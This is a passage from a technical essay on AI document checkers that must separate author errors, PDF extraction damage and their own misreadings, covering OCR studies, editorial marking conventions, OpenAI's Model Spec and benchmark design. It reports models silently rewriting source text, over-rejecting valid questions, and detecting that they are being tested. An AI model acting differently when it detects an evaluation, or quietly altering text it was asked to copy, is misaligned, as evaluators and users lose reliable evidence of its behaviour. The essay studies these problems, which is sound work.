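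Next, it can search the rest of the contract. If clause 6 adds a fixed fee of €900, nothing is wrong. The contract may also state the total in words. If that total is €7,010, either the words or the figures are wrong, but the error could still be the author's or the pipeline's.

If the table in the page image has a fourth line for delivery, extraction dropped it. If the image has the same three items and the same total, extraction is probably not the cause, provided that the model can read the image properly.

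Enlarging the image makes that more likely. In ten-point type scanned at 300 dots per inch, a digit is about 29 pixels high. If the software sends the whole page, Claude's size limits reduce this to about 19 pixels for recent models and about 10 for older ones. In Tang and Shin's test, models began to make more mistakes at about 20 pixels. If the software sends only the price table, the digits can keep their full height. The table has to be cropped from the original scan, because stretching the reduced image only enlarges the blur.

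### One report, nine conversion tools

A second extraction tool helps only if it reads the document in a different way. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* gives a good example. The consortium, which works on accessible formats for people who can't read ordinary print, ran nine conversion tools on the 317-page final report of a Canadian public inquiry. It compared about 70,000 words of running text. (The two million words in the title are probably the total for some 30 runs.)

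The consortium first treated the PDF's text layer, exported with Adobe Acrobat, as the correct text. Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 differed from it on 3.34% of the words. But many of these differences came from errors in the text layer, which had turned the capitals V, I and X into lower case, so that "COVID-19" became "COvID-19". A second program, MuPDF, produced the same errors because it reads the same layer. Anyone who took the match between Acrobat and MuPDF as confirmation would have blamed the inquiry for "COvID". A blind person using a screen reader would also have heard the damaged text.

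The consortium attributes the overwhelming majority of the differences to the text layer. But the faults it lists add up to only about 660, and 3.34% of 70,000 words is more than 2,300. Passages misaligned in the comparison may account for many of the rest.

Three words from the report show how different routes can identify the cause:

| Printed page | Text layer | ABBYY FineReader (traditional OCR) | Tools with a language model | Cause |
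|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | COvID | COVID | COVID | Damaged text layer |
| theme (should be "them") | theme | theme | "them" in most tools | Author's typo, which the models hid |
| Portapique (a place) | Portapique | Portapique | "Portuguese" in Mistral OCR | Model's misreading |

A checker with only the text layer and one vision-language model would find a disagreement in each row but couldn't tell which version was right. The traditional OCR program breaks the tie correctly all three times. It isn't always right, though. When set to English only, it turned "Résumé" into "Resume" and made six similar errors. With French added, only one error remained.

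Running the same tool again exposes some errors but not others. Mistral OCR wrote "Portuguese" in all five runs, and the conversion program Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven. Equalify Reflow, in which Claude edits a first transcript against the page image, made changes that varied between runs. One run changed "reading" to "hearing" in a passage about a woman reading about the shootings, and another changed Highway 4 to Highway 2. Comparing the runs would have exposed those two changes, but not the correction of "theme", which Reflow made every time.

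The consortium also tested a stricter prompt for Gemini, which told it to copy the text character for character even where it was clearly wrong. With the original prompt, Gemini had made four changes, including turning the surname "Mae" into "Mac". With the stricter prompt, it made zero to two changes per run over five runs, averaging one. Two of those runs misspelled a name in the Mi'kmaw language, so the consortium is too generous in concluding that the instruction made Gemini safe on everything that matters. The consortium also ran the original prompt only once, so part of the improvement could be chance.

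### Papers as PDFs and as LaTeX

Using the author's original file avoids most of these problems. Zhang and Abernethy proposed giving a model a scientific paper as a PDF, as OCR text or as LaTeX, but tested only the PDF and LaTeX versions. They expected OCR errors to do considerable harm, especially in important formulas, but left testing this to later work.

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained much from LaTeX. OpenAI's o3 found the named error in 50.6% of papers with LaTeX, up from 48.2% with PDFs, and o4-mini found it in 38.8%, up from 38.0%. The two Gemini models did 3 to 4 points worse with LaTeX. These figures slightly understate the effect of switching, because Zhang and Abernethy reused the PDF result for the 29 of the 245 papers that had no LaTeX file. Among the papers that had one, Claude's gain was about 15 points instead of 13.

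An original file can lack information that the PDF has. The LaTeX versions came without figures, and without the page and section numbers that a reader needs to find an error. A checker with both versions can take the formulas from the LaTeX and the figures from the PDF.

This experiment doesn't show whether having the original file reduces false accusations, because Zhang and Abernethy estimated the share of correct findings only for PDFs. There, two judging models both accepted between 23% and 36% of the reported problems, depending on the checker. The judges could be wrong too. In one case, a checker reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the author's withdrawal notice mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, called it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. If a report identifies the exact line, its reader doesn't have to guess which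 equation it means.

### Correcting text without the page image

If a model has neither the page image nor the original file, it can only infer what damaged text used to be. Suppose the extracted total is "€7,#10". The only clue to the missing digit is the sum of the items, which suggests a 0. If the supplier typed a 9, a model that fills in a 0 removes the error the client wanted it to find.

Damaged words usually offer more clues to the original text than damaged digits do, but not always enough. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) includes a badly damaged OCR passage from an 18th-century book. The passage begins "bke up at Sx in the Mo.r aig". The time is evidently six in the morning, but "bke" could be "woke" or "broke".

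The study, subtitled "No Free Lunches", tested how well seven language models could correct such text without seeing the page. The test passages came from 18th-century English publications and from Finnish newspapers printed between 1836 and 1918. GPT-4o reduced the character error rate by 58.1% in English but only 11.9% in Finnish. The best open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, reduced it by 38.7% in English. All six open-weight models increased the error rate in Finnish, by 19% to 77%.

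None of the open-weight models officially supported Finnish. We would expect this result if the models were relying on their language prior, since a model's guess about a damaged word depends on how well it knows the language. The result also fits earlier work, which was mixed. Kanerva and colleagues cite one study in which most models improved historical English text and another, covering several languages, in which models often made the text worse.

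For someone who wants the text exactly as printed, the figures also overstate the models' performance, because the scoring ignored changes from old letters to modern ones, such as from the long s (ſ) to an ordinary s. When these changes counted as errors, GPT-4o's improvement in English fell to 34.9%, and it made the Finnish text 10.1% worse instead of 11.9% better.

The Llama models usually added an explanation of their corrections, such as a note that they had changed "pi&ure" to "picture". The researchers removed these explanations automatically because they wanted only the corrected text. A document checker should keep them so that readers can see each guess and reject it if they disagree.

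Adding the page image reduces the need to guess. Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, ran a commercial OCR program on 107 short handwritten documents in English and had GPT-4o correct the results:

| What GPT-4o received | Character error rate | Serious errors per document | Cost per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uncorrected OCR text) | 3.81% | 5.11 | $2.26 |
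| OCR text | 1.21% | 1.86 | $6.17 |
| Page images | 0.92% | 1.79 | $9.81 |
| OCR text and the first page image | 0.85% | 1.20 | $8.94 |
| OCR text and all page images | 0.72% | 1.21 | $12.69 |

A language model counted the serious errors, so those counts are less certain than the character error rates. Using the text and images together gave the lowest character error rate but cost about twice as much as correcting the text alone.

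Providing only the first page image helped nearly as much as providing all the page images. In one document, the first page image showed that the OCR program had read the letter "i" as the number 1, and GPT-4o then correctly restored the word "in" on a page whose image it hadn't seen. That was a good inference, but a checker should not report it as something it read on that page.

*Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) reports similar success with 30 pages of German city directories from 1754 to 1870. The researchers gave the model both the image and a faulty transcript, which brought the character error rate below 1%. They explain that with the image, the model only has to find mismatches between page and transcript, so it has less need to guess.

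A model may still rewrite the text when it has the page image. Equalify Reflow had every page image available, and it paraphrased more than any other tool in the DAISY test. The models in these three correction studies are all old. Current ones probably guess better, but they still can't recover a digit from text that no longer contains it.

### Separate marks for errors and doubtful readings

After checking, a model has to tell the reader what kind of doubt remains. Editors of historical texts have long used marks for this. The best known is "sic", Latin for "thus". A writer puts it in square brackets after an error in a quotation to show that the error was in the original, as in "The supplier shall recieve [sic] payment".

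A writer who adds "[sic]" claims that the word is wrong and that they copied it correctly. A model that has seen only extracted text can't confirm that the copy is accurate. If it wrote "nal speci cation [sic]", it would be blaming the author for a ligature that the software had lost.

Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions and papyri also need to mark letters they can't read with certainty. At a meeting in Leiden in 1931, scholars agreed on a set of signs, now called the Leiden conventions. For digital editions, the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains tags that make similar distinctions in a form software can process.

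Suppose a paper contract has this sentence: "The supplier shall recieve €960 within 30 days of …" The author misspelled "receive". The 6 is faint and could be an 8. A punched hole has removed "days", but the editor can infer the word from the context. A stain covers the end of the sentence, and there is no way to tell what was there. An editor could mark the four problems like this:

| Problem | Leiden conventions | TEI |
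|---|---|---|
| Misspelling by the author | rec⟨ei⟩ve | `<choice><sic>recieve</sic><corr>receive</corr></choice>` |
| Faint digit | €96̣0 | `€9<unclear>6</unclear>0` |
| Lost word that the editor can infer | [days] | `<supplied reason="lost">days</supplied>` |
| Text that the editor can't recover | [- - -] | `<gap reason="illegible"/>` |

With the Leiden signs, the sentence becomes "The supplier shall rec⟨ei⟩ve €96̣0 within 30 [days] of [- - -]". The angle brackets show where the editor has corrected the author, the dot under the 6 marks a doubtful reading, and the square brackets mark text missing from the page. A reader can tell that the spelling mistake is the author's and that the price needs checking.

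In the Leiden version, the original spelling appears only if the editor adds a note. The TEI version keeps both spellings, with `sic` for what the page has and `corr` for the correction, so software can display either. That would have solved the problem with "theme" in the DAISY test, because a model could have offered "them" to readers who wanted a clean text and "theme" to those who wanted an exact one.

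Both systems are designed for editors who have examined the page, so neither has a special mark for damage by conversion software. A developer could add one, such as `<gap reason="extraction"/>`. The client doesn't need to see these tags, because a model can explain the same distinctions in ordinary sentences.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, also covers how they should handle doubt. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a model that reviewed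 a contract without seeing the page images should tell the client so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should, as a rule of thumb, mention its uncertainty whenever this would or should change what the user does, especially if a mistake could have serious consequences. It should first try to fill gaps from the context or from trusted sources, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain.

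The 2025 version ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Hedging has a drawback, since a hedged wrong answer ranks below giving no answer. A report about a suspicious total contains at least two statements, one about what the model saw and one about the cause. The model can be confident that the extracted items don't add up to the extracted total and still be unsure whether the error is in the source or in its own reading. If it hedges the whole report, it casts doubt on the part it is confident about.

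In one example from the 2025 version, a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that it can't quite make out the label and ask for the name of the medicine. The example treats both a bare refusal and the guess "ibuprofen" as violations. This case is easy because the model can tell that it can't read the label. A label that seems clear but gives an implausible dose would be harder, because the label might have a printing error or the model might have misread a decimal point. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

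The 2025 version also has a rule for copying and converting text, which works much like "sic". A model should not change anything it wasn't asked to change, but in a chat it may point out that a change is needed. In one example, a user asks the model to add type labels to a short program that contains a bug. The model should leave the bug in place and describe it underneath.

However, under the same rule, the model should follow the instructions without comment when another program will process the output. If one model transcribes and a second reviews, the second would then receive no record of the first model's doubtful readings. A developer can avoid this by including a field for such readings in the output format, as TEI does with `unclear`.

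Under the same guidance, a model that makes a significant error should acknowledge it at once and then correct it or ask what to do. If the model has told the client that the supplier overcharged, and a page image then shows the missing delivery line, it should explicitly withdraw the accusation, because the client may already have written to the supplier.

These are aims rather than descriptions of how the models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In OpenAI's March 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. These scores cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so they give little indication of how well the models report uncertainty.

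### Replies for three levels of certainty

A useful reply states what the model saw, how it saw it and what would settle the matter. Here is how that might look for the contract. In the first case, the model has compared the extracted text with an enlarged page image and searched the whole contract for other charges:

> The total on page 3 appears to be €900 too high. The three items add up to €7,010, but the printed total is €7,910. The extracted text and an enlarged image of the page show the same figures, and I found no clause that adds another charge. I suggest asking the supplier to confirm the total before you pay.

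The reply leaves room for a charge agreed outside the contract, which the model couldn't know about. In the second case, the model has only the extracted text:

> The items I received add up to €7,010, but the total on page 3 is €7,910. I only have text extracted from the PDF, so a line of the table may be missing. Does the table in your copy have a fourth item of €900? If not, the total may be wrong.

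This reply doesn't accuse the supplier. It asks the client for one observation that would distinguish between the two most likely causes, and the client can make it without knowing anything about PDFs. In the third case, the model has a poor scan and can't read one of the digits:

> I can't tell whether the total on page 3 is €7,010 or €7,910, because the second digit is blurred in the scan. The items add up to €7,010, but I haven't used that to fill in the digit, since the printed total may be wrong. A sharper photo of the last line of the table would show which it is.

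None of the replies gives a percentage. The 2025 Model Spec advises against percentages unless the user asks for them, and models' stated confidence is too unreliable to justify them anyway. Telling the client that the model had no page image is more useful than saying it is 70% sure.

### Can there be too many caveats?

One objection is that people stop reading warnings if they see too many of them. In hospitals, doctors who get constant alerts from prescribing software learn to click them away. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and other phrasing that interrupted conversations, in response to user feedback. Five months later, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec.

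The feedback suggests that people found the caveats annoying. It doesn't show that they ignored them, and it concerned everyday conversation rather than document checking. Still, the objection is right about a warning that appears on every finding. Suppose a checker reports 100 errors and 10 of its reports are wrong. If all 100 carry the same warning, a finding with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as if there were no warnings. If the checker attaches warnings to only 15 findings, and these include 8 of the wrong ones, a finding with a warning has a 53% chance of being wrong (8 / 15), compared with about 2% (2 / 85) for one without, so the reader knows which findings to check first.

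A model can only do this if it can pick out the doubtful findings. Facts about how the text reached the model are a better basis for a warning than the model's stated confidence. The software can record whether the model received page images, how tall the letters were and whether two extraction tools disagreed. A limitation that affects the whole document, such as missing page images, needs only one sentence at the top of the report. Individual warnings can then be kept for findings where something specific is in doubt and the client can act on it.

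Rare warnings also have a drawback, because readers may take the absence of one as a guarantee. In the example, two wrong findings still carry no warning. A 2% risk is too high for a bank account number, so the client should confirm it with the supplier even if the model expressed no doubt.

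## Testing whether a model blames the right cause

To find out how far to trust a model's reports, a developer needs documents whose faults have known causes. In ordinary documents, the cause can stay uncertain even after an expert has looked, so it is easier to build documents and decide in advance whether the author made an error and whether the software damaged the text.

### Five contracts

Those two decisions give four kinds of document. Here is how they might look for the supply contract, with its items at €4,200, €1,850 and €960:

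| | The pipeline is faithful | The pipeline does damage |
|---|---|---|
| The source is correct | Three items and a total of €7,010 | The page also lists €900 for delivery and a total of €7,910, but extraction drops the delivery line |
| The source is wrong | Three items, but the author typed €7,910 instead of €7,010 | The page also lists €600 for delivery, the author typed €7,910 instead of €7,610, and extraction drops the delivery line |

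In a fifth contract, neither the author nor the software makes a mistake. The total of €7,910 includes the fixed fee of €900 in clause 6, so the model is wrong to expect a different total.

The contract with the total of €7,010 is a control, with nothing odd in it. In the other four, the model receives the same price table, with three items and a total of €7,910, so it can't succeed just by knowing what extraction damage usually looks like. The contract with two faults also tests whether a model stops looking too early. If it finds the missing delivery line and blames extraction for the whole difference, the client overpays by €300.

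A tester can't plant a misreading, because the model itself produces it. But models copy typed text almost perfectly, so the tester can run the contracts first as typed text and then as page images. If a model goes wrong only on the images, follow-up questions can help show why. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions like these in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, after asking a model about photographs, such as where a pictured insect is native to. They asked the model whether the picture showed that insect, then asked again with three wrong names. If the model recognised the insect but had answered the original question wrongly, they repeated that question with the name included.

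For a contract, the tester could ask the model for only the digits of the total, then supply the correct digits as text and repeat the review. Vo and colleagues warn that such tests don't prove that an error had a single cause.

### What the model is able to find out

If the model receives only the price table and can't open anything else, it can't tell the four contracts apart, so its best answer is the base rate of each cause. For example, if the software caused 70% of the mismatches in the test, the author 20% and the model's expectation 10% (leaving out double faults), the model should give those three figures every time.

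The Brier score rewards this. With several causes, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes for all of them, so the average ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2. A model that always states the base rates scores 0.46, one that is always certain the software is to blame scores 0.60, and one that always gives each cause a third scores 0.67.

The model can't guess what share of mismatches the software caused in a test, so the prompt should state it, for example as the result of a hand-checked sample. The tester can then change that share. If the tester lowers it to 20% and the model still answers 70%, the model isn't using the information.

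In another version of the test, the model can open the page image and search the rest of the contract. The image shows whether a delivery line is missing, but the model has to search the contract to tell an author's error from the fee in clause 6, because the page shows three items and €7,910 in both cases. A model that accuses the supplier after checking only the image hasn't ruled out the fee.

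The testing software can record which checks the model makes. The test should include some cases where no check helps, such as one where the only scan cuts off the price table. Otherwise a model that opens everything would look as good as one that chooses its checks well.

### The scores

The test needs at least five scores:

1. False accusation rate: of the cases with a correct source, the share in which the model blames the author.
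2. False self-blame rate: of the cases in which only the author made an error, the share in which the model blames the pipeline or its own reading.
3. Missed error rate: of those same cases, the share in which the model mentions no problem or decides that the text is right.
4. Brier score over the causes.
5. Useful check rate: of the cases in which a check would have changed the answer, the share in which the model made that check.

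A tester can't tell false self-blame from a missed error without knowing which oddities the model noticed and then dismissed. But asking the model to report oddities changes the result. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on image questions that had no valid answer, for instance because the text was blurred or the question contradicted the picture. GPT-5 noticed the problem in 15% of cases without a warning and in 84% when the prompt told it to check first. Testers should therefore run the cases both with and without the request.

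The next table shows invented results for 1,000 cases, with the base rates above. The first model always assigns 100% probability to the pipeline, and the second always uses the base rates as its probabilities. The third investigates, then assigns 70% to the cause it chooses and 15% to each of the others.

| Score | Always blames the pipeline | Always states the base rates | Investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
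| Accuracy of the most probable cause | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False accusations (800 correct sources) | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| False self-blame (200 author's errors) | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Missed errors (200 author's errors) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.465 |
| Useful checks | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average accuracy across the three causes | 33% | 33% | 70% |

All three have the same accuracy, but only the third would ever tell the client about an overcharge. Someone who looked only at accuracy and false accusations would prefer either of the others. Reciting the base rates even gets a slightly better Brier score, so a model's Brier score means little unless we compare it with that baseline.

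The last row makes both constant models easy to spot because it gives each cause equal weight, regardless of how common that cause is. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies a similar score to models' statements about which information influenced their answers. A model that always claims an influence, never claims one, or answers at random scores 0.50.

This problem appears in published results. In *OCR-EDR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether 900 real OCR outputs matched the page. InternVL3.5-8B was right 52.7% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be, but the other reported scores imply that it approved nearly everything, accepting all 457 good outputs and 426 of the 443 faulty ones.

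Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem in the study by Zhou and colleagues. When told to check first, it rejected 79.5% of the valid questions and 61.5% of the invalid ones, and gave the right reason for only 7.25% of the invalid ones. When told to check if needed, it rejected 19.5% of the valid questions and 81.3% of the invalid ones, and gave the right reason for 42.3% of the invalid ones. A bad score can therefore come partly from the prompt.

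### How many cases the test needs

To measure a rate p to within d with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases. For a false accusation rate of 17% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.03², or about 600. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

All 600 cases must have a correct source, because a model can only make a false accusation when the source is correct. Measuring false self-blame takes a separate sample of cases where the author made the error. The invented test has 200 of these, so its 20% false self-blame rate has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 680 cases.

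The false accusation rate is easy to confuse with the share of accusations that are false. For the GPT-5 paper checker, 17% was the share of findings that were false. The third model in the table has a false accusation rate of 17%, but 49% of its accusations are false, since it makes 136 false accusations and 140 correct ones. The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many author's errors the tester puts in.

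Several versions of one contract aren't independent cases, because a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong. The formula for judges with correlated errors also applies here. With four versions per contract and a correlation of 0.2 between them, 600 cases are equivalent to only 375 independent ones, and the tester needs about 960 to match 600 independent cases. The effect can be at least this large. In one benchmark with 180 planted errors in 15 papers, a reviewer's detection rate of 73.3% had a margin of error of 8.6 points, compared with 6.5 points for 180 independent cases.

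Small tests can make a checker look safer than it is. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that labels failed steps in an agent's work. The program raised no false alarms in 21 clean cases, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13%. To show the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean cases with no false alarms.

### What existing benchmarks cover

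Most tests of AI reviewers plant errors in a document and count how many the model finds. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to alter the LaTeX of machine learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. This produced 713 altered papers, which were compiled into PDFs. Each reviewing model could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, and its lists included the planted error 39.1% of the time. The benchmark has no unaltered papers, so it can't measure false accusations. Since the models read PDFs, we also can't tell whether they overlooked an error or received a damaged version of it.

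In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best of 11 systems found 71, the worst found 30, and all 11 together found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures.

Litvak used Word files, partly to avoid problems with reading PDFs. A deleted sentence looks the same as one lost when text is extracted from a PDF, so a model given PDFs would have had some reason to blame the software. But the study didn't measure false positives, so we don't know how many of the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers were justified.

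In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then tested 12 reviewing systems on both the altered and unaltered copies. The highest detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, the judges rejected less than 10% of the objections to the unaltered copies.

One of the benchmark's planted errors is especially useful for testing attribution. The label of a cross-reference is misspelt in the LaTeX, so the PDF reads "section ?" where the number should be. The mistake is in the author's file, and the author's typesetting software printed the question mark, but it looks like extraction damage. If a model noticed the question mark and blamed the conversion, that would be false self-blame, but the benchmark would record only that the model had missed an error.

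The table shows which of the four combinations each benchmark covers, and whether it scores the model's explanation of the cause:

| Benchmark | Correct source, faithful pipeline | Correct source, damaged text | Wrong source, faithful pipeline | Wrong source, damaged text | Scores the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if the PDF reached the model intact | No | No |
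| Litvak | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only the type of OCR error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

FaithC4, the set of pages with deliberate misspellings, belongs in the third column, but it measures only how exactly a model copies them. None of these benchmarks combines an author's error with pipeline damage, or includes cases where the same visible text has different causes. Tests of outdated knowledge cover mistaken expectations, but separately from the other causes.

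Zhou and colleagues use the closest thing to a direct score for attribution. It requires a model to explain correctly why a question has no valid answer. The causes include blurred or hidden text, which is like pipeline damage, and false claims by the user. But the document itself is never wrong, so the test can't show whether a model would blame the author for an error the author made.

Other studies trace errors within a smaller part of the process. In *AgentHallu* (2026), models identify the step where an agent's work went wrong. In one example, a person introduced an unverified claim at step 8, but the model blamed step 10, where the agent repeated it. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) presents a way to measure layout errors separately from character errors in OCR, but it requires the correct text for comparison. *OCR or Not?* (2026) sorts extraction errors by cause, such as OCR, layout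 or the prompt. It takes these causes from a language model's explanations, so they can't be used as an answer key for testing another model.

### Planted and natural errors

Detection rates depend heavily on how the testers chose the errors. GPT-5 found 60% of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in their own papers, but only 39.1% in FLAWS, where Xi and colleagues had removed errors that the models planting them considered easy or could find themselves. Only 468 of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote remained after all the steps. Litvak also discarded a first set because the models found nearly everything in it. Removing easy errors makes a benchmark harder, but it can also make the benchmark less representative of the mistakes people actually make, whose distribution nobody knows.

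Pipeline damage is easier to collect from real software. When a page's text is known, as in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, a tester can reuse the errors that parsers made on it. For example, one parser read a degraded copy of a page and changed "payment.completed" to "payment.completes", an error that looks just like a programmer's typo.

A test that deliberately damages text must not mark where the damage is. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how agents learn from incomplete records of their work. They deleted about a quarter of the characters in blocks of 32 and left the gaps unmarked, because an ellipsis would have shown the agent where to be careful.

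Tests should ideally include natural errors too, as *AtomCite* (2026) does in testing whether models can correct page references, but then someone has to establish what caused each error. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer service agents, suggests a way to do this. The system reruns a failed task, changing the model, the instructions or the tools separately to see which change affects the result. If none of the reruns isolates the cause, the label stays "unknown". A tester could do the same for documents by rerunning a review with the author's original file instead of the extracted text.

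### Errors in the grading

An unaltered document can still contain errors, like those the GPT-5 paper checker found in published papers. If a tester counts every objection to an unaltered paper as a false accusation, the most careful reviewer may get the worst score. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this by having each objection judged separately, but the judges often disagreed. The correlation between any two judges was only 0.32 to 0.58 for general objections to unaltered papers, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 when they only had to decide whether a review had found a known planted error. Short contracts that the tester writes from scratch are less realistic than published papers, but the tester can much more easily make sure they contain no other errors.

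Planted errors can be invalid too. Human checkers for FLAWS accepted 53 of 59 errors planted by Gemini and 57 of 59 planted by GPT-5. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels in an older set of scanned pages were wrong. A model that scores near 100% on such a test must be reproducing many of the wrong labels.

A grader that reads the document through the same pipeline as the model can also accept a false accusation, as probably happened when the GPT-5 paper checker reviewed its own finding about the lost root sign. Zubeldia and colleagues checked objections about mathematics with part of Skepthical, their own reviewing system and one of the 12 systems in the test. If that part misreads an equation, it may accept Skepthical's mistaken objection to that equation. The grader should instead receive the original file and a list of every planted fault.

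The choice of OCR program can also affect the results. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, it changed models' accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Repeating the test with a second program, as *AtomCite* did, shows whether a model has learned to recognise damage in general or only the errors typical of one program.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Gemini 3 treated a correct date in its prompt as a sign of a test, and an obviously mismatched price table beside a button for opening the page is a much stronger hint. If every document contains exactly one planted error, a model can also learn this pattern and blame the author more readily than in ordinary use.

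Developers can make the test harder for the model to recognise by mixing the cases with ordinary reviewing work, including many documents with nothing wrong. They can also compare the test with records of real use. Nobody knows the true cause of most oddities in those records, but developers can count how often the model opened the page image after finding one. If it does so in 90% of test cases and 30% of similar real ones, its test score is weak evidence of how it treats a client's contract.

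## Training a model to blame the right cause

Telling a model to copy exactly what it sees only partly works, so researchers have also tried training models to read differently. No published study appears to have trained a model on documents where the author, the software and the model itself could each be at fault. In the closest study, *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to mark the characters it can't see in a damaged document instead of guessing them.

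### Marking hidden characters

KIE-HVQA, a dataset by He and colleagues, has 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. To make many of the test questions, they used software to locate each character of an answer, then blurred or covered some of them at random. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged whether each damaged character, cropped out of the image, was still visible. When the two models disagreed, a person decided. Cropping was sensible because the models could otherwise have guessed the character from the rest of the word.

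Each character has one of three labels, which determine what the model should do:

- Legible: copy the character.
- Partly hidden, but a person could still recognise it: copy the character and mark it as partly hidden.
- Unrecognisable: leave the character out and mark the gap.

In one example, something covered the second digit of the carbohydrate figure on a food label. Qwen2-VL-7B answered "54.1g". The trained model wrote a 5, a marker for a hidden character, and then ".1g".

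The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, it imitated worked examples that paired images of damaged words with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, wrote the reasoning from GPT-4o's descriptions of them. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

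advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, for the legible characters, the damaged characters and the final text. Each score is

1 − (edits needed to correct the output) / (length of the longer string).

Suppose a stain hides the first zero in a total of 7,010, and the reward is the average of three scores, for the legible characters, the damaged character and the final text. An answer that marks the gap gets a reward of 1. An answer of "7,010" with no mark scores 0.8, 0 and 0.8, so its reward is 0.53 even though the guess is right. If two of four answers mark the gap and two guess, each answer that marks the gap has an advantage of +1 and each guess has an advantage of −1.

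This reward also discourages needless doubt. If the zero is perfectly clear and the model marks it as hidden, it again earns only 0.53. (The paper gives a second formula that seems to add a penalty for miscounting characters, so the exact reward is uncertain.)

The table shows the results on the test questions, where 100 is a perfect score:

| Model | Legible characters | Damaged characters | Final text | Average |
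|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained model, after imitation | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained model, after reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The comparison with the commercial models, all from 2025 or earlier, probably overstates the trained model's advantage. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on perfectly legible characters, yet it matched the trained model on ordinary questions about text in photographs. It may have lost many points by not following a marking scheme that the trained model had been trained to use. The gain over the untrained model is also unclear, because the paper reports identical scores in every column for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. At least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

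When the reward counted only legible characters, the model scored 44.2 on damaged ones, below the 57.3 it had reached by imitation alone. So training a model only to read clear text well can apparently make it worse at recognising what it can't read.

Current OCR models may have this problem. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for reading documents that compares the output with a reference text and gives zero for output that is too long or repetitive. The reward has no term for marking doubt. If the model can't make out a digit that is in the reference, it might earn credit for guessing but never for leaving a gap.

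Training on hard images doesn't necessarily stop a model from inventing text. When Tang and Shin trained a 4-billion-parameter model on barely legible text, the share of words it read correctly rose from 57% to 70%, and it got stuck repeating itself less often. But in the outputs where it didn't get stuck, the share of words that weren't in the correct text stayed about the same.

### Training cases with a known cause

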